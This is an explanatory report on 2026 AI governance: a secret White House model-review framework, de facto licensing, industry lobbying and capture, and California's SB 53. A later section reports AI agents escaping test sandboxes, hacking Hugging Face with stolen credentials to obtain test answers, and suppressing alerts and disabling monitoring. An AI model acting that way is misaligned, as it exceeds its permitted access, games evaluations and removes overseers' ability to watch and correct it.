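OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launching it on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected to stagger the release but not to need government approval for each customer. About 20 companies got access at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more cautiously that the company had told the government about the partners' participation, and adds that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default".

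On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. Ten days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both labs.

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They met the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On August 4, the White House met AI companies to discuss the document. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, demanded "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates", Fortune (2026) reported.

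Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that only big companies had read the secret rules and that the White House had largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the rules to be published. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the records and sued for them. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, joked that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed.

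In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release anything about the framework. By early December, Congress had still passed no law on the subject.

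### Does the word "licensing" fit?

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* defines approval regulation as minimum testing requirements combined with a government license that depends on the tests. Under de facto licensing, no law requires the government's permission, but companies wait for it because they expect to suffer if they don't.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps in 2026 together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after the government shut off a competitor's best model, and the center infers that OpenAI took the shutoff as a threat.

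OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that cooperating was the strongest path to a broad release. The two explanations are compatible, because a limited preview would have been a strange choice if OpenAI had thought it could simply launch the model.

Fable 5 fits the label less well. Government testers had spent weeks probing its safeguards, but Anthropic released it without waiting for approval and Commerce acted afterward, which was closer to a product recall. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and the worst version of licensing.

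The clause against "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", which defenders of the order can cite, limits only the section that contains it. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export controls. The first clause could therefore be accurate and still give Anthropic no protection. Under a third clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

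Sacks gave a better defense of the order, saying it was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for routine updates. The events of June are consistent with this, since OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was competitive with an early Mythos on a test of hacking ability. But limiting the requirement to a few models does not stop it from being a license. The order also contains no step-change test, and the NSA's threshold is classified. After the signing, Sacks kept warning against an "FDA for AI", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

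Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later advised the White House on AI, objected from the other direction, arguing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created an involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. He had also pointed out that most lab employees have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. According to SmarterX's summary, he proposes that the government stop clearing individual models and have government-certified auditors check each lab against its own safety framework. This is close to the audit duty that California dropped and Illinois adopted.

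Ball's point shows that the label fits only in part. The government's permission mattered in practice for GPT-5.6, but there was no known minimum that a developer could meet to earn it. India's 2024 advisory lacked one too, although the ministry never used its permission rule to hold back a model. It is unclear whether the US reviews have become a permanent system. There were only two cases, both in one month, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell which later releases went through it.

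### Executives who wanted rules after all

Some of the people who had paid for deregulation disliked what replaced it. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Politico report in which executives at frontier companies called the administration's approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process". According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), a policy adviser to several labs said companies were "walking on eggshells" because they feared that complaining could bring export controls.

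This was a real change, but the executives were mostly asking for predictability rather than strict rules. A published procedure that approved every model within a week would have satisfied Lekas's complaint. Some companies had also supported regulation already. Anthropic had backed SB 53 and was calling for a legal power to block unsafe models. OpenAI had favored licensing in 2023, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

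Just Security doubts that the largest firms were losing much. It argues that a company with good access to the White House may gain more from officials' discretion than from a statute, because discretion can keep smaller rivals out. The selective preview of the framework supports this, as does the law firm A&O Shearman's advice that companies approach agencies early about becoming trusted partners. Access seems to have been valuable but unreliable. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before releasing Fable 5 and still lost the model in three days.

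### Compared with a published statute

A statute could give the government the same power to stop a release, but it would change what the company and the public could know and challenge.

| | The system of 2026 | A published licensing statute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Classified threshold, unpublished framework, and a letter with immediate effect | Threshold and procedure available before a developer starts training |
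| Reasons | No specific security concern in the letter to Anthropic | Written findings that the developer can answer |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights under the order, and an untested claim against the export controls | Review by a court, on a standard set in the law |
| Equal treatment | An order to Anthropic, a request to OpenAI, and no action over similar findings from GPT-5.5 | One test for every developer above the threshold |

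The unequal treatment is the most worrying part, because the administration already had a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. When the export controls came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them. This does not prove that the security concern was a pretext, and the restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later count against that theory. But if the government withholds its reasons, a company that suspects retaliation cannot check whether it is right.

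Appeal was possible in principle. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued over the controls, arguing that access to a model is not an export. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the controls but complied, and got its model back in 18 days by negotiating. Few courts would have been faster, so a right to appeal would help a lab only if a judge could act within days.

The strongest argument for the 2026 approach is that it is fast. If a jailbreak really did give attackers a new weapon, the government could not wait for a hearing. The Center for American Progress accepts this argument and concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days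 before the letter arrived, with outside assessment of the risk and protection against political favoritism.

An agreed scale for judging jailbreaks might also have prevented the shutdown, a source told Axios (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, based on Anthropic's evidence. The government would need to make that judgment itself, since a lab has a reason to be lenient when grading jailbreaks of its own models.

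There is a reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. But the threshold, the procedure and the results could still be public. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested that the NSA keep a private test and let anyone submit a model to it. Labs already publish their results on biological and cyber risk without publishing the questions.

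## Did industry pressure cause the reversals?

The AI industry had opposed published rules for years before some of its executives complained about secret model reviews in 2026. In nearly every reversal since 2024, a government dropped, softened or delayed a measure after companies objected to it. Many critics conclude that the companies caused the reversals, and some add that the companies have captured their regulators. But a government can have its own reasons for dropping a rule that companies hate, and a company that causes a reversal by pointing out a real mistake has not captured its regulator.

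### What counts as regulatory capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process or result by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in a way that others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. Evidence that the industry had a motive or benefited from the change is not enough.

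A letter from 1892 illustrates the danger of relying on weak evidence. The lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter records only what one interested lawyer expected, though scholars have long quoted it as proof of capture. OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the EU AI Act is likewise evidence only of an interested party's views.

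In the best-known theory of capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek and acquire rules that benefit them, for example by keeping competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Any capture by AI companies in the reversals was mostly of this kind. Carpenter and Moss think the label is less likely to fit when elected politicians deregulate openly than when an agency quietly departs from what the legislature intended.

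Some definitions of capture are much looser. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes it as any process through which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, the advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 captured California's legislature, and so did Anthropic when, in July 2025, lawmakers took a revenue threshold for the bill from its proposal. The definition covers all successful lobbying, so it cannot distinguish harmful influence from ordinary influence.

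Companies sometimes get a rule changed because their objection is correct. For example, a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce led lawmakers to close an unworkable exemption in SB 1047. A policy can also match an industry's wishes because the public's interest happens to coincide with the industry's, as Carpenter and Moss (2013) point out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*.

Good arguments and pressure often come from the same people. In the mathematical model in *Regulatory capture and quality*, an industry can try to influence a policymaker in two ways, one of which also produces information that improves the rule. The chance of influencing the policymaker gives the industry a reason to supply that information, so a policymaker who can't be influenced may end up with worse rules. This is a problem for AI regulation because labs know more about their models than anyone else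 does.

### What research on AI companies has found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed experts in government, academia and think tanks about how companies influence AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. These are the channels that experts most often considered important:

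| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which risks and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, at work and socially | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers and control the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their models or share only favorable ones | 9 |
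| Status | Officials defer to executives' prestige and technical reputation | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence press coverage | 7 |

Only four experts named donations. Most worried that companies would bring about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors. Most also did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI at the time. The study helps explain how influence works, but it reports expert opinion from before the earliest of the reversals.

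Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more confident that capture is widespread. They collected 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 instances of 27 patterns of "corporate capture". The most common involved arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation". But a company can make that argument and lose, so counting how often news articles describe it cannot show whether it changed a decision. Another common category, violations and contentious readings of existing law, mostly involves breaking or stretching rules rather than changing them.

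Another worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 public comments that US agencies received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory. Public comments played only a minor part in the reversals, however, because most came from governors, legislators and presidents, who do not have to collect them.

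### The causal argument

The claim that industry pressure caused a particular reversal needs four premises:

1. Companies opposed the measure and had the means to influence the decision.
2. Without their pressure, the decision-maker would have gone ahead.
3. The change matched what the companies had asked for.
4. No other cause explains the change as well.

Anyone who also wants to call the reversal capture has to show that the change went against the public interest.

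### Opposition and lobbying money

The companies' opposition is on the public record in nearly every case, and they had the money to lobby. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, puts spending in the first half of the year at about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft, much as in earlier years. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company.

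Federal lobbying totals are poor evidence about the reversals, because they cover everything a company raises with federal officials. They also leave out lobbying in the states, where the fights over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act took place. Anthropic outspent OpenAI, yet it had supported some of the rules that other companies opposed. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $37 million since the start of 2024, but roughly half of that was spent in 2026, after most of the reversals.

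Access can matter more than spending, and lobbying totals would not include contacts such as the phone call from David Sacks that preceded the cancelled signing in May 2026.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest such network in AI, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

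A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

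The side that spent less won the race, and the winner did not oppose regulation, though the race is often cited as a warning to lawmakers. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this race was an exception. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting.

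Both networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The industry's largest spending on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's side spent to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million in total on 68 House and Senate seats. That figure excludes races for state office, for which Meta had set up its own committees in 2025.

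A super PAC can report a high success rate even if it does poorly in competitive races. For example, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4, although most of the money came from crypto.

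*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasizes anger over data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Voters were not judging frontier safety rules in particular.

Leading the Future did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when Trump repealed Biden's order, so its money cannot explain either decision. But Horowitz had announced in 2023 that his firm would fund like-minded candidates and oppose others. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a threat can influence officials before any money is spent. It should have less influence after November 2026 if White is right that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics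 was clearly not working.

### Would the rules have survived without the pressure?

The strongest evidence that pressure changed a decision comes from the 2026 US order on model reviews. Trump cancelled the signing within hours of Sacks's call, and the version he later signed gave the government much less time with each model. He may already have had doubts, but he is unlikely to have invited the executives if he had planned to cancel.

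SB 53 is close to a clear case of industry pressure causing a reversal. California's legislature had approved yearly audits in SB 1047 a year earlier, so it probably did not object to them itself, and an Assembly analysis attributed the removal of SB 53's audit clause to opponents' concerns. It is less clear whether Newsom would have signed the bill with audits in it. Governor Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act also reportedly followed industry pressure, but nobody outside her office knows what she would have done without it.

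Without industry pressure, India's ministry would probably have kept its permission rule for a while, since two ministers were still defending it three days after the advisory came out. But the rule had no legal basis, so it might not have lasted long.

In the other cases, the decision-maker was already leaning toward a reversal. Newsom's earlier vetoes, Governor Polis's reservations about Colorado's law and Commissioner Virkkunen's early talk of a delay in the EU all suggest this.

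Trump would very likely have repealed Biden's order even without industry pressure, since his party had promised to. It is less clear whether he would have withdrawn the diffusion rule. His administration continued to control chip exports, so the rule could have survived in some form if Nvidia and foreign governments had not complained.

### Did the companies get what they asked for?

Companies sometimes got everything they asked for, as with India's withdrawal of its permission rule, the veto of SB 1047 and the federal repeals of 2025.

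More often, the companies got part of what they asked for. The European chief executives got a shorter delay than they had requested, and only on the high-risk duties. The final versions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Colorado's law were lighter overall than earlier versions, but each also became stricter in some way. One would expect bargaining to produce partial matches like these, so they are evidence that the companies influenced the results, but not that they controlled them.

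Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents had asked, but gave different reasons from theirs. The veto alone doesn't show whether he reached his decision independently or chose reasons that would sound better to the bill's supporters.

### Rival explanations

Poor drafting explains only part of the reversals. Many of the rules were badly written. India's left terms undefined, and the EU's imposed duties before the standards were ready. The companies that had to comply would notice these faults first, and governments are right to listen to them. But if drafting were the only problem, governments would have fixed the faults and kept the duties. The EU came close to doing this when it waited for the standards, but India's ministry and New York's governor dropped the disputed requirements.

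A government may also fear losing companies to another state or country. This explanation is strong because it would hold even if no company lobbied. A governor of California already knows that technology companies and their employees pay a large share of the state's taxes, and France and Germany wanted leading AI companies of their own.

But companies encourage this fear. Wei and colleagues found that companies regularly told policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Some threats to leave were also empty, such as Altman's 2023 threat to pull OpenAI out of Europe. Fear of China can also lead to regulation, and it was a main reason for the diffusion rule.

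Politicians' ambitions are harder to separate from industry pressure. A governor who hopes to run for president may avoid annoying rich donors even if none of them asks for anything. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if the donors acted deliberately, for example by threatening to fund an opponent. Ambition can also lead politicians to support regulation. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, which suits a politician who wants a national reputation.

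The change of president explains the federal repeals of 2025 better than any other cause, since both happened within four months of Trump taking office. It cannot explain the reversals in California, New York and Colorado, where Democratic governors vetoed or softened measures that Democratic legislatures had passed, or in India, where the same ministry issued the advisory and withdrew it. Even at the federal level, the effects of party and industry are hard to separate, because a party can adopt its donors' views long before it wins an election. The Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order several months after Horowitz had promised money to like-minded candidates, but there is no public evidence that donors' views led to the repeal promise.

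### The industry's defeats

Companies have also lost many of these fights, including both 2025 attempts to preempt state laws through Congress and the campaigns to replace or pause the EU's duties on general-purpose models.

Illinois and California both considered yearly outside audits of frontier developers, and the technology industry lobbied against them in both states. Illinois kept the audits and California dropped them, so industry pressure alone cannot explain California's decision. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 a year earlier plausibly explains part of the difference, because it gave Wiener a reason to remove anything that might lead to another veto.

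The AI labs also disagreed with one another over SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI later changed its position on SB 53.

Other organized groups also tried to shape AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from education, health care, law and the media, where AI threatens established businesses and professions. For example, the actors' union supported SB 1047 largely because it was concerned about digital copies of performers. The paper also claims that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would shut out their competitors, which matches what most of the experts told Wei and colleagues.

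### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic, the lab that had most often supported regulation, had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft was weaker than the bill already before Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its contents.

The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The potential harm would have to include more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Anthropic had a direct interest in the court requirement, because Commerce had cut off two of its models with a letter that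 June.

The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It called for independent evaluators to check the labs' models, but it let the labs pay them and required the evaluators only to register with the Commerce Department.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, a month after releasing their own draft. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer wrote that Anthropic's version made it much harder to block a model and set no standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had worked to pass SB 53 with Anthropic's support, said he was "viscerally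 angry". Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite its wording on preemption, which it called "not precise enough".

Part of the draft is defensible. No US statute lets the government block a model, and a court hearing would have given labs the reasons and the right of appeal that they lacked in June. But the preemption clause would have replaced the state duties that Anthropic had helped to pass. Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, and a leak is one of the few ways outsiders can compare their public and private positions. The episode also shows that pressure can come from advocates as well as companies, since advocates with far less money made a lab revise its position.

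### How much each case supports the lobbying explanation

| Case | Best evidence that pressure mattered | Strongest rival | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's advisory | The ministry dropped the clause that founders had attacked | No legal basis | Moderate |
| SB 1047, August 2024 amendments | Wiener said they met "core concerns from industry leaders" | Real flaws in the bill | Strong |
| SB 1047, veto | Opponents' access to Newsom, who later signed a lighter bill | His own doubts about such bills | Moderate |
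| SB 53 | An official analysis cites opponents' concerns | Lack of qualified auditors | Strong |
| RAISE Act | A reported veto threat after industry pressure | A vague legal standard | Moderate |
| Biden's 2023 order | Campaigning by investors and trade groups | A new president | Weak |
| Diffusion rule | Complaints from Nvidia and cloud companies | A new president and foreign objections | Moderate |
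| EU high-risk duties | The chief executives' letter | Missing technical standards | Weak |
| Colorado's AI law | Companies' warnings and xAI's lawsuit | The governor's reservations from the start | Moderate |
| US order on model reviews | Trump cancelled the signing hours after Sacks's call | Officials' own fear of slowing American labs | Strong |

The evidence that industry pressure caused a reversal is stronger when officials amended a measure that then went ahead than when they abandoned one, partly because amendments leave a better record. A legislature's analysts may write down whom a change was meant to satisfy, while a governor can give any reason for a veto.

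Strong evidence of industry influence does not prove capture. The removal of audits from SB 53 comes closest to proving it. California's own expert group had called outside assessment "essential", a reasonable measure of the public interest, though the group had not asked for this exact kind of audit. After companies campaigned for the change, the legislature moved away from the group's advice and toward what companies wanted. But this happened only once, in a law that added other duties the industry's associations opposed. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, and weak when influence reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. SB 53 is at most weak capture.

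Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws looks more like corrosive capture in form, because he used federal agencies to pursue what Congress had just refused to do. Carpenter and Moss describe a precedent from the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. But it is unclear how much companies shaped the AI order.

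Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring capture by how far an agency has departed from what a statute intended. That test fits few of the reversals, because most of the measures never became statutes or were changed by the legislatures that had passed them. It will be easier to apply once agencies have enforced the surviving laws for a few years. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected more officials to take industry jobs at that point, because people who had written or enforced the rules would be especially valuable to the companies subject to them.

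## What makes a safety requirement last?

Industry pressure helped remove or weaken many AI rules, but several that companies fought are still in force. To last, a rule must stay in force through changes of government and attempts to remove it, and it must change how developers act.

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models led the company to turn both off worldwide, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days. India's March 2024 advisory lasted longer, although lawyers doubted that it was legally binding. The ministry was still building on it long after dropping the permission clause.

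A law's requirements can also survive its repeal. In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 226, which repeals California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law protecting children's data online. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the replacement is similar but stricter, so counting the repeal as a defeat would be misleading.

### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

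SB 53 has survived so far, but events in the summer of 2026 showed how little one of its main duties covered. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

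In its later complaint against OpenAI, the state alleged that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack and that it lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face concluded that the intrusion was meant to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

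Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. None of these incidents triggered a duty under SB 53, probably because the law counts most kinds of incident only once someone has died or been injured, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody.

The public therefore depended on what the labs chose to reveal. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public.

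Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. He asked the court to order changes to the company's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and payment of $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

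SB 53 may still have helped the state indirectly. Bonta accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety, and SB 53 requires large labs to put such promises in writing.

### Why some reforms unravel

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studies American reforms that benefit the general public but hurt organized groups. He argues that passing such a law is only the start of the political fight over it, because the public soon stops paying attention while the groups that lost stay organized.

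Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes who holds power and gives enough people a stake in keeping it. Airline deregulation is one of his examples of success. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. Going back would have meant creating a new agency and disrupting companies that had adapted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 fared worse. It removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the same congressional committees could still grant new ones, and they did over the following years.

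Research also links the survival of government programs to elections. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that they were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that created them. Biden's executive order fits this pattern, but the state laws on frontier AI have hardly faced such a shift. California's governorship passes in January 2027 from Newsom to Xavier Becerra, a fellow Democrat.

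These findings apply only partly to AI safety rules. Many federal programs pay people who will defend them, whereas people spared an AI catastrophe never learn that a rule prevented it. A safety rule needs other defenders. Auditors are the most obvious candidates, because if the law requires audits, a profession will come to depend on that requirement.

Auditors would want audits to continue, but not necessarily to be strict, because an auditor that a lab can replace has a financial reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs (quoted in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

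### The case for starting light

Defenders of SB 53 argued that a weak law would make a stronger one possible later. Their argument needs four premises:

1. A light rule can pass where a heavy one fails.
2. The light rule survives long enough to build on.
3. Experience with it makes a stronger rule easier to pass.
4. Lawmakers strengthen the rule before the harm that a heavier one would have prevented.

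SB 1047 and SB 53 are good evidence that a light rule can pass where a heavy one fails, since the same senator took both to the same governor a year apart. There is less evidence about whether light rules last, because SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months and no legislature has yet tried to repeal it.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois is the best evidence for the claim that light rules lead to stronger ones. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, copies the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws and adds yearly outside audits. It also requires stronger internal channels for whistleblowers, according to DWT. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper.

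The technology industry's lobby opposed the audits, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI had not supported California's SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. That law probably made it easier for OpenAI to change its position, because the company already had to publish a framework and follow it. An audit adds an outside check on that work.

Pritzker signed the Illinois law 15 days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the incident cannot explain the law. Lawmakers had other reasons to worry by then, including the alarm over Mythos that spring, but Illinois did not need a public loss-of-control incident to act.

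The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its substantive obligations begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The new duties are also modest, and a lab that promises little in its framework can still pass the audit. The audit clause survived the legislature, but we will not know whether it constrains labs until the end of the decade.

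### OpenAI asks California for more

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and better protect the whole development process against cyberattacks. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face but excludes a model that takes over the lab's own systems, although OpenAI had found that its escaped models also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. Boone reports that in October the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

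The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, and lawmakers had little time to act on it. OpenAI then formally endorsed four bills that the legislature had already passed. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, admits that the company had declined to endorse some of them earlier and attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities. Newsom signed all four:

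| Bill | What it does | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent organizations to assess AI systems | September 9 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence | September 9 |
| SB 1119 | Protects minors who use companion chatbots, and requires independent child safety audits | September 10 |
| AB 1864 | Requires gene synthesis companies to screen customers and orders | September 30 |

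OpenAI's endorsement is weak evidence that company support made these laws possible, because it came on September 9, after the votes. Newsom signed two of the bills that same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both, arguing that they would add separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing.

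SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate the auditors but do not require frontier labs to hire them, and the auditor registry is not due until January 1, 2029. So after September, California required outside audits of chatbots that talk to children, but not of labs' stated plans for preventing mass casualties.

Newsom also vetoed some AI and privacy bills, but he signed SB 947 over the opposition of the California Chamber of Commerce. The law stops employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

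### Newsom returns to what he vetoed

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including some from SB 1047. He asked how to require outside evaluation of models, independent checks of safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) links this shift to public alarm after the breakouts. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that the order did not itself require a kill switch.

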